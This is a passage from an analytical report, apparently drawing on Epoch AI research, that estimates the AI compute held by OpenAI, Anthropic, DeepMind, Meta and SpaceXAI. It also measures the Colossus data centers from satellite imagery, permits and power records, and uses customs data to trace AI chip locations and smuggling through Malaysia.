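Because OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, Epoch AI assumes that it keeps its old chips and that each year's new ones match the mix Nvidia was selling outside China, usually about a quarter earlier. Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of two chips, one needing 1,500 watts and the other 1,000. Epoch AI would estimate that OpenAI added 40,000 of each, with the first type using 60 megawatts and the second 40. It would then convert each type to H100e.

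Power per H100e fell as OpenAI added newer, more efficient chips. These figures include each chip's share of the server and other computing equipment, but not cooling:

| Chip | Watts per chip | H100e per chip | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 930 | 0.32 | 2,900 |
| H100 | 1,450 | 1 | 1,450 |
| B200 in a 72-chip rack | 2,090 | 2.53 | 830 |

OpenAI's fleet in 2023 needed about 1,940 watts per H100e, as much as a fleet with its power split evenly between A100s and H100s. The capacity OpenAI added in 2025 needed about 960 watts per H100e, which fits a mix with roughly two-thirds of the power in Blackwell chips. This decline results from the assumed chip mix, and OpenAI has not published a list of its chips that could confirm it.

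Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment. If they also include cooling and power losses, the estimate for the end of 2025 falls to just over a million H100e.

Spending provides a separate check. Dividing a developer's yearly spending rate by the price of an H100e for a year gives the number it could rent. Epoch AI uses this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024:

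$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 per hour × 8,760 hours) = about 209,000 H100e

The spending method gives 1.64 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million from the power method. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, about 30% more than the power method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of each year, while the spending figures cover whole years and are weak evidence of how much compute it had in December.

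### Five developers at the end of 2025

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Sum | 6.1 million | |

These figures from Epoch AI count the chips available to each developer, including any that were idle. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the uncertainty of these figures.

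Anthropic's figure depends on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a rival, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes OpenAI using its larger capacity as a selling point, so any bias would probably make Anthropic's number too low. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 980 for the rest. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e for 1,377 megawatts.

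The power figures put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but its reported 2025 cloud spending of $6.8 billion was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have spent relatively less because much of its capacity arrived late in the year, or because its Trainium chips and TPUs were cheaper to rent. Data centers give some support to the three-quarters figure. Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi probably provided Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google.

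The five developers together used about 38% of the estimated 16 million H100e in operation, or 31% of the 20 million sold. The 38% is the better comparison because the developers' figures cover only running chips. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, their combined total is probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, or 33–47% of operating compute.

A longer delay between sale and use, of two quarters, would raise the share to around 47%. It would reduce the total in operation to 12 million H100e. It would also reduce the sum from 6.1 million to around 5.6 million, because the estimates for DeepMind and Meta start from chips their parent companies own.

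### What the rest of the compute does

About 10 million operating H100e were outside these five developers' fleets. Google and Meta account for part of that. Subtracting their frontier labs' compute from Epoch AI's estimates of each company's operating chips leaves about 1.8 million H100e at Google and 0.8 million at Meta, although Google rents some of its 1.8 million to Anthropic.

Much of Meta's remaining compute runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. These systems now use the same basic architecture as language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. They support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them a lot of compute. Google has an advertising business of similar size, as well as search, maps and translation.

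Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest. Likely users include smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and developers of models for images, sound, biology and robotics. Cloud companies' own services based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may account for up to another 5% of the world's operating compute.

### Why DeepMind's figure is so uncertain

Google does not disclose how much compute DeepMind gets. The chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that about half of Google's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, without explaining whether she was measuring it in dollars, power or operations. The Cloud half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models as well as chips rented to outsiders. The other half includes DeepMind's research and Gemini's consumer products, but also advertising. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate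 DeepMind's share of each half:

3.4 million operating H100e × (50% × 35% + 50% × 57%) = about 1.6 million

Its plausible ranges are 20–60% for the Cloud share and 40–80% for the internal share. DeepMind would have 1.0 million H100e with both shares at the bottom of their ranges and 2.4 million with both at the top. This spread covers almost the whole published interval, so a better count of Google's chips would not narrow the interval much.

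The other evidence on DeepMind's share is indirect. SemiAnalysis attributes about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind training. Adding Gemini's consumer products could bring DeepMind to more than half of Google's compute, which would leave none for advertising if Cloud really had half.

Alphabet also spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, about $8 billion of it on compute. Google probably pays less than $1 per H100e-hour for its TPUs, so if half of its $16.8 billion went to compute, DeepMind would have had about a million H100e for research alone. Epoch AI thinks this estimate may be too high, since part of the money goes to other activities and the share spent on compute is unknown.

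Meta's interval is wide for the same reason. Epoch AI attributes about half of Meta's operating compute to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier AI division, with a range of 33–80%, and calls the estimate rough.

### Research and serving users

Developers can use only part of their compute to build new models, because they also need compute to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, and only a minority went to the final training runs of released models.

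Anthropic gave research a larger share. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, it spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, or about 60% of its cloud bill. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third for serving customers. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers is consistent with this, but Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which is more than Downing's total. Downing's total agrees better with earlier reports that Anthropic spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and planned to spend $6 billion in the second.

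If Anthropic used 27% of its compute to serve customers and OpenAI used half, Anthropic could match OpenAI's research compute with a fleet about a third smaller. The comparison is approximate because a dollar does not always rent the same number of chips, particularly when a company pays different rental prices.

### Anthropic's spending in late 2026

From July to September 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, more than in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026.

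Half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for short-term capacity, which the company said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Most or all of that money probably went to SpaceX. SpaceX reported about $5.03 billion of revenue that quarter from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

SpaceX's contracts suggest how large the premium is. Google agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If these are Blackwell chips, they equal about 280,000 H100e, and the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Anthropic's June contract covered about 325,000 GPUs and, on similar assumptions, costs a little over $3 per H100e-hour. Three-year contracts in August 2025 cost $1.30 to $1.60. Rental prices have risen since then, so only part of the difference is due to the shorter term.

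These prices allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's fleet. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, $5 billion rents about 1.5 million H100e for a quarter. At $3 to $4.50, the other $5 billion rents 0.5 to 0.75 million. Anthropic would then have used a little over 2 million H100e on average from July to September. This is plausible given the 1.19 million it had at the end of 2025, the roughly 200,000 that Amazon added in Indiana and the capacity from SpaceX. If the whole $10 billion were spent at $1.50 per H100e-hour, the estimate would be 3 million.

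Anthropic may want far more compute from SpaceX. Musk said in November that Anthropic was seeking another 10 gigawatts (Seyfferth 2026, *Musk*). SpaceX had about 1 gigawatt in total at the end of March, so it would have to build far more to supply that.

### Plans for their own infrastructure

Anthropic is also setting up dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, which it expects will replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic is leasing far more infrastructure than it is buying. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet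 started, covering chips, buildings and power. Some of the power contracts last 20 years, about four times as long as the chip leases.

Augment Pulse reports that Anthropic will lease even the TPUs that Apollo and Blackstone are helping to finance, with Broadcom covering part of the risk that the chips lose value. Broadcom is also helping Anthropic pay rent on its chips through up to $42 billion of notes, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. Such a lease gives Anthropic most of an owner's control, but Anthropic still has to make the payments if demand for its models falls.

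### Whether owning matters more than access

What a developer can train or serve this year depends more on the compute it can access than on the compute it owns. OpenAI used more compute than SpaceXAI and Meta's frontier lab while owning almost none of it. Microsoft owned about 3.3 million H100e, but much of that capacity ran other companies' work, including OpenAI's. Google owned the most compute in the world and still rented more from SpaceX.

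Owning chips also does not guarantee that a company can use them well. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented out the data center after delays in connecting it to its other sites and mismatches between the sites' chips. Anthropic could use it because it did not need to combine it with SpaceX's other sites.

Ownership has a larger effect on cost. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips cost it less than half as much as comparable Nvidia chips rented from a cloud company, because Google avoids Nvidia's prices and the cloud company's profit. With the same research budget, DeepMind can therefore use about twice as much compute as a developer that rents Nvidia chips.

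Owning compute also makes a developer's supply more secure, although a long contract can provide much of that security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended spending less than some rivals as a way to avoid overcommitting. taekim argues that Anthropic underestimated demand and would suffer for it, and Anthropic's expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter supports this. A developer that signs too many long contracts could instead owe hundreds of billions of dollars for chips it no longer needs.

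Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX is the clearest example of how ownership of compute could limit a developer. If SpaceX gave notice at the earliest dates, Anthropic would lose the capacity under one agreement by early April 2027 and under the other by the end of May. It would have only 90 days to replace compute that cost it about as much in the third quarter of 2026 as all its other compute combined.

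## Colossus: measuring a data center from images, permits and power records

The capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX is at two sites in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The sites are a good test of how well outsiders can measure a data center, because SpaceX later published some of the numbers that researchers had estimated from satellite images.

In those images, an AI data center can look much like a warehouse. Epoch AI tells them apart by the cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, the rows of backup generators, and the substation that connects the site to the grid.

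### Dating the construction

Free Sentinel-2 satellite images are frequent enough to show when crews clear land and finish roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at about 30 centimeters per pixel, which researchers buy or order for a particular date.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared at a former Electrolux factory. By September 2, 131 days later, 100,000 H100s were online. SpaceX gives a similar figure, 122 days, in its *S-1/A*, an amended S-1 filing.

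Epoch AI and SpaceX give different build times for Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), land clearing began by February 28, 2025, and the first chips were running by October 19, 233 days later. SpaceX gives 91 days, so it must have started counting around July 20, long after land clearing began.

The gaps between images limit how precise the dates can be. Epoch AI lists one cluster running at Colossus 2 on January 13, 2026, and two on April 6, so the second could have started at any time in between.

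### From 121 chillers to 242,000 H100e

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling capacity limits how many it can run. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and size of its fans. The model's output leads to the IT power, which is the electricity for servers and networking without cooling:

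IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

On September 8, 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. To convert this to chips, Epoch AI divides the IT power by each chip's rated power times 1.74, which covers the rest of the server and the network. A B200 in a 72-chip rack is rated at 1,200 watts and equals 2.53 H100e:

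- 200 million watts ÷ (1,200 watts × 1.74) = about 95,800 chips
- 95,800 chips × 2.53 = about 242,000 H100e

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That gives a range of 143 to 280 megawatts, or 173,000 to 339,000 H100e.

SpaceX later put the first cluster at about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts. That is 278,000 H100e, 15% above the estimate based on the chillers. SemiAnalysis had already estimated roughly 110,000 chips in September 2025, according to The Decoder.

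One GB200 unit contains two B200 chips, so the name GB200 could have caused a factor-of-two error in the chip count. Each processor counted is one B200, because SpaceX's power figure works out to about 1,900 watts per processor. That is right for one B200 with its share of the server and about half of what two would need.

SpaceX's 210 megawatts covers only the servers, so Epoch AI multiplies it by 1.14 to get the IT power. The later stages follow the same pattern:

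| Date | What the images showed | IT power | H100e running |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 chillers, turbines not fully connected | – | 0 |
| October 19, 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | First large array of dry coolers working | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, turbines for about 900 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

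The last row is less certain than it looks. SpaceX had said the next phase would add at least 220,000 chips and over 400 megawatts, but not when. Epoch AI concluded from the cooling and turbines that the whole phase was running by mid-June, but each could support slightly less than the 946 megawatts it recorded. The shortfall is well within the error range, though some of the chips may have started running later.

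### How far to trust the cooling model

The model's estimate for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, closely matches a figure derived from a permit. The building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so that flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts.

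The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value in cases where Epoch AI had one, such as a known number of chips. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on these cases, so it may do worse on new ones. Product specifications suggest that errors of a factor of two are possible.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outside fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

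### Turbines, substations and permits

The power supply gives a second estimate. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* cites a May 2025 document from the city utility, which was supplying Colossus 1 with 150 megawatts and had a request for 150 more. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, concluded from satellite images that the site now has the full 300 megawatts. It also counted 12 gas turbines of about 16.5 megawatts each, which bring the site's total to roughly 500 megawatts.

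This fits Epoch AI's estimate of 340 megawatts of IT power. For companies other than hyperscalers, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.4 to get peak facility power, which here comes to 476 megawatts.

Whether these figures agree depends on whether the turbines are counted. The Greater Memphis Chamber described the permitted turbines as emergency backup. Without them, 300 megawatts would support only about 214 megawatts of IT power at that overhead. But Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's deal for all of Colossus 1 gave it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. Either the turbines run when demand is high or the site needs less cooling power than Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI also estimates that data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity, so average demand may be well below the peak.

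Counting turbines is easier than determining their capacity. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) used satellite images to count the turbines at Colossus 1, and the model of the larger ones was visible from the property line. The make and capacity of 14 smaller turbines remained unclear. One report put their capacity at 2.5 megawatts each, less than a sixth of a larger turbine's.

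Air-quality permits usually list the number and capacity of generators, but in Memphis they covered only some of the equipment, so they only partly solve this problem. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) reports that the county permitted 15 turbines in July 2025, after xAI had installed 35 without permits.

The official record was no better in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI generates power for Colossus 2. Groups that sued in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts.

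Mississippi had issued a permit for 41 turbines in March, according to the NAACP (2026), but these were permanent machines separate from the ones in the images, and none of them were on the site in May. Counting their 1.2 gigawatts as well would have nearly doubled the site's apparent power. Permits can also be missing from public websites, and applicants can ask regulators to black out details as trade secrets.

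The Southaven turbines stand at a former power plant across the state line from Colossus 2, so an image of the data center alone would miss its main power source. The plant can also serve more than one building, which makes it hard to work out each building's share of the power. This will get harder, because Musk has announced two more data centers in Southaven (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

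The turbines no longer limit Colossus 2's power. The data center is now connected to the regional grid and adds nearly a gigawatt of demand, according to The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026).

### Installed but not running

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Satellite images suggested that it had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI now estimates that only 239 megawatts of IT power was in operation that month, because some of the new cooling equipment was unfinished. By its timeline, the site did not come close to a gigawatt until June.

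SpaceX also distinguishes installed chips from running ones in its own accounts. It reported a "Nameplate Compute Draw" of 1.0 gigawatt for the two sites combined at the end of March 2026. The company calculates this by multiplying the number of installed GPUs by the power each one draws, including its share of the server's power, and notes that the result is not actual consumption. The two clusters it described as online at Colossus 2 account for 430 megawatts, and Colossus 1 for about 300. The remaining 270 megawatts or so probably came from chips that SpaceX had installed for the next phase but not yet brought fully into service.

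In September 2025, Colossus 1 probably had more chips than it could power and cool. Workers had removed some of the chillers, and a new substation did not appear to be connected yet. Epoch AI therefore lowered its estimate from 276,000 H100e to 209,000, although there was no sign that any chips had left the building. It restored the higher figure for November onward, when the substation was due to start supplying power. An image from February showed the connecting cables.

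Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes thermal images that showed more than 30 unpermitted turbines running at Colossus 1. Such images show which turbines were running on the day they were taken, but not how much of their power reached the chips.

### Unknown chips and unknown users

If xAI had filled the first stage of Colossus 2 with H100s, the same 200 megawatts would have supported about 138,000 H100e instead of 242,000. SpaceX disclosed its chips, but most owners don't disclose theirs. In those cases, Epoch AI assumes that a building holds whatever chips its owner was buying one quarter earlier.

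Researchers cannot make that assumption when a landlord leases the building to an unnamed tenant. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists no owner for a 473-megawatt site in Malaysia. Even when the owner is known, the user may be secret or change. After Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1 in mid-2026, the only difference Epoch AI noted in the next satellite image was some solar panels.

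This matters for proposals to use satellites to check compliance with international agreements on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as one method among several, since permits and company statements are not reliable enough alone. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database. An image could show that a site had grown beyond an agreed size, but an inspector would need other evidence to learn who was using it.

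### The record for the largest site

Colossus 1 held the record for the largest AI data center from September 2024 until June 2025. Since then it has passed between Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX:

| Date | H100e | Site | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 80,000 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | Google DeepMind |
| September 2024 | 100,000 | Colossus 1 | xAI | xAI |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | Colossus 1 | xAI | xAI |
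| June 2025 | 300,000 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | 370,000 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) |
| December 2025 | 470,000 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | 490,000 | Prometheus | Meta | Meta |
| March 2026 | 690,000 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | 760,000 | Prometheus | Meta | Meta |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic and Cursor |

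The order is uncertain where two sites have similar estimated compute, as in February 2026, when Meta's lead over New Carlisle was only about 4%. For record holders, Epoch AI expects 80% of its compute estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and 80% of its dates to be within three months.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the records through May 2026 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. When it randomly varied the data to allow for errors, most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

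The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling about every ten months, or by a factor of 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difference implies that compute per watt at the largest sites rose by a factor of about 1.4 a year, in line with the improvement in leading chips.

The record may grow more slowly for a while. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million H100e in February 2027, whereas doubling every seven months from June 2026 would give about 2.5 million by then. It expects no other site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

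### Databases of sites

Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025 with 13 sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. On November 18, 2026, the database had 96 sites, 76 at least partly running and 20 under construction. Epoch AI estimates that these sites together had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power, and that the database covered 46% of operating AI compute by early December.

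Copies of the database can mix IT power with facility power. AIAIAI.FYI lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts now and 2,065 megawatts planned, and describes both as the power of the whole site. The first figure is Epoch AI's IT power. The second appears to be facility power, because Epoch AI projects IT power of 1,531 megawatts. The list therefore makes it look as if the site's power will more than double, when the planned growth in IT power is about 62%.

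SemiAnalysis sells access to a much larger database of 5,000 facilities. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), SemiAnalysis draws on property records, permits, power usage, public-records requests and satellite images, and uses computer vision to speed up the tracking. Few outsiders can check the database because it is a paid product. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, November 2026) used it to identify 3.6 gigawatts of SpaceX capacity under construction across several sites.

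### Checking sites against shipments

Counting chips by site shows where they are, when they started running and sometimes who uses them, but only for the sites included. Shipment counts lack these details but can cover nearly every chip. Epoch AI has even applied its method to Huawei's site in Horinger, China, where company disclosures are scarcer.

Each count can be used to correct the other. If the known sites held more compute than the industry was estimated to have sold, the sales estimate would have to be too low. Amazon's sales volumes, in turn, showed that Epoch AI had overestimated the number of Trainium2 chips outside the two large sites it had studied.

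Epoch AI also needs the shipment count to estimate what share of the world's compute its site count covers. The known sites had 5.2 million H100e in operation in March 2026, or 26% of the 20.2 million sold through the end of 2025. This comparison assumes that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. If they took two quarters, only about 16 million would have been running, and the same sites would have made up about 33% of the total.

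Agreement between the counts is weaker evidence when they share inputs. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 554,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 550,000 for everything xAI owned. But Musk's companies disclosed chip numbers for both sites, and that estimate would naturally use the same disclosures. Where a site's chip type is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of the owner's purchases, so an error in those estimates would carry over into the site count. The power estimates from cooling equipment and turbines are the most independent part of the check, because they don't depend on how many chips Nvidia or Google sold.

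## Malaysia and the Emirates: where chips sit, who owns them and who uses them

Customs records can help show which countries AI chips go to, because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and must cross a border to reach anywhere else. Counts of chip sales do not show the destination country, and site databases miss too many data centers to give national totals. In October 2026 Epoch AI published the AI Chip Imports explorer, which uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports the main result, that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18%.

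The US share is rising. Epoch AI puts the US share of compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78%. If the 72% figure covers all compute up to June 2026, the US share at the end of 2025 was about 68%, assuming sales of 20 million H100e by then and another 13 million in the next six months.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so its average chip has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

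### From customs records to compute

None of the standard customs codes that most countries share is only for AI equipment. The Federal Reserve's (2026) series of "AI-related imports", which relies on these codes, starts at about $24 billion for January 2022 alone. Nvidia's data-center division earned $15 billion in the entire following fiscal year, so most of that $24 billion must have been other equipment, such as ordinary servers and computer parts.

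The choice of trade code can also change which countries appear to lead. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses the code for processors, under which world imports were $304 billion in 2023. China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea took more than half of these imports, and the United States took relatively little. But this code also covers processors that Asian factories put into phones and laptops, while many AI chips enter the United States inside finished servers, which have a different code.

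The code for finished machines gives a more plausible result. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026. If 78% of the 13 million H100e sold in those months went to the United States, the imports come to about $14,000 per H100e, close to the price of a B200. The match is partly luck. The import figure includes ordinary servers and the rest of each AI server, which raises the average, while Google's TPUs cost far less per H100e, which lowers it.

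Goods that cross several borders are another problem. A chip may travel from Taiwan to Mexico, where a factory builds it into a server, and then to the United States. Adding up both countries' imports would count it twice, so researchers have to subtract what each country sends on. Hong Kong's large imports are a poor guide to how many chips stay there, because most of the goods are soon re-exported.

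The exporter and the importer each record a shipment, so comparing these "mirror" records can reveal errors. Taiwan recorded $1.87 billion of computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Notebookcheck puts Malaysia's imports for that month at $1.96 billion, only 5% higher, although the two categories may not be identical.

The records for trade between Malaysia and China differ far more. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some gap is normal because importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, and an exporter may record Hong Kong as the destination of goods that end up in Shenzhen. Smuggling would explain a sixfold difference, which is too large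 to come from freight.

Even complete trade records would omit chips that never cross a border, so Epoch AI adds data on domestic production. This matters most for China, because of Huawei.

Customs records give values in dollars, but the compute a dollar buys depends on the chip. At the server prices used to count Nvidia's sales, $1 billion buys H100 servers with about 30,000 H100e of compute or Blackwell racks with about 54,000 H100e. A country that bought early would therefore have less compute than its spending suggests.

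### Europe and the next largest countries

The remaining 18% covers Europe, the Gulf, Japan, South Korea, India, Southeast Asia and everywhere else, so no country in this group comes close to the United States. A Federal Reserve comparison from October 2025, based on known AI clusters, put the European Union at about 5% of the world's capacity and all countries outside the United States and China at about 12%. If Europe makes up the same proportion of the explorer's 18% as the European Union does of that 12%, its share is about 7%. Microsoft owned a larger share than either figure at the end of 2025.

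Pilz and colleagues say that the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, play a marginal role in AI supercomputing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public machine for AI research, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s. Measured in H100e, that is 0.03% of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

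Country rankings below second place are unstable because a country could rise several places if it opened one large data center or if researchers found one they had missed. At the end of 2025, 1% of the world stock was 200,000 H100e, less than the Colossus 1 data center holds.

### Shares by owner

The United States has a larger share of the world's compute by ownership than by location, and China has a smaller one:

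| | Share by location, end of 2025 | Share by owner's nationality, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 68% | at least 78% |
| China | about 10% | about 5% |
| Everywhere else | about 22% | at most 18% |

The American ownership figure covers the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. It is a minimum because it leaves out many smaller American owners, which are in the last row.

If these estimates are right, American companies owned at least 2 million H100e outside the United States, or nearly half of the compute outside the United States and China. The two columns come from different methods, and an error of a few percentage points in either would change that result a lot.

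China's gap instead comes from smuggled chips. The ownership count assigns these to their first buyers, while the location estimate is meant to include them in China's total. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100e by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world stock.

Neither column shows who uses the chips. One partial measure of use is the compute used to train notable models. Poleg finds that American and Chinese developers account for nearly all of it, in a database limited to models whose training compute is known or estimated. By this measure, the rest of the world's share is far below 18%.

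### Malaysia: many chips, unknown importers

Malaysia's AI data centers grew quickly, especially in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Notebookcheck reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of this equipment in the first four months of 2025, 32% more than in all of 2024.

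These figures allow a rough upper estimate of the compute that had arrived by April 2025:

- 2024: $4.9 billion of H100 servers = about 145,000 H100e
- January–April 2025, if all H100 servers: $6.45 billion = about 190,000 H100e
- January–April 2025, if all Blackwell racks: $6.45 billion = about 350,000 H100e

The total is between 335,000 and 495,000 H100e if every dollar was spent on AI servers and every server stayed in Malaysia. China's records suggest that quite a few servers left Malaysia.

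The number of planned data centers is a weaker guide to how much compute is running. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports 117 approved data center projects, but an approved project may be years from opening and may hold no AI chips once finished. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* repeats an earlier forecast that Malaysia would be the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, which also concerned data centers in general.

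Nvidia's accounts show little about where chips are or who owns them, because the company reports revenue by where it bills the customer. It has said that nearly all of the data-center revenue it bills to Singapore comes from American customers, who use Singapore to centralize invoicing. Revenue from an American company's chip in Johor can therefore appear under Singapore.

The Malaysian government doesn't know who owns many of the chips. Fortune reported in March 2025 that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. On December 1, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and asked Washington for a list. The News International reports that regulators and customs officials lack complete records of Nvidia's data-center customers.

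Megaspeed is registered in Singapore and has affiliates in Malaysia. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. At the prices above, that is between 135,000 and 250,000 H100e. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, could not clearly establish who ultimately owns Megaspeed and thinks some of the owners may have ties to China. The United States added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its trade blacklist in November 2026, on suspicion of diverting chips to China.

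*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses location verification, in which chips report their own location, as a way to detect smuggling. It could confirm that a server was still in Johor, but it would not reveal that the company renting it was in Hangzhou.

### The Emirates: small licensed fleets and very large plans

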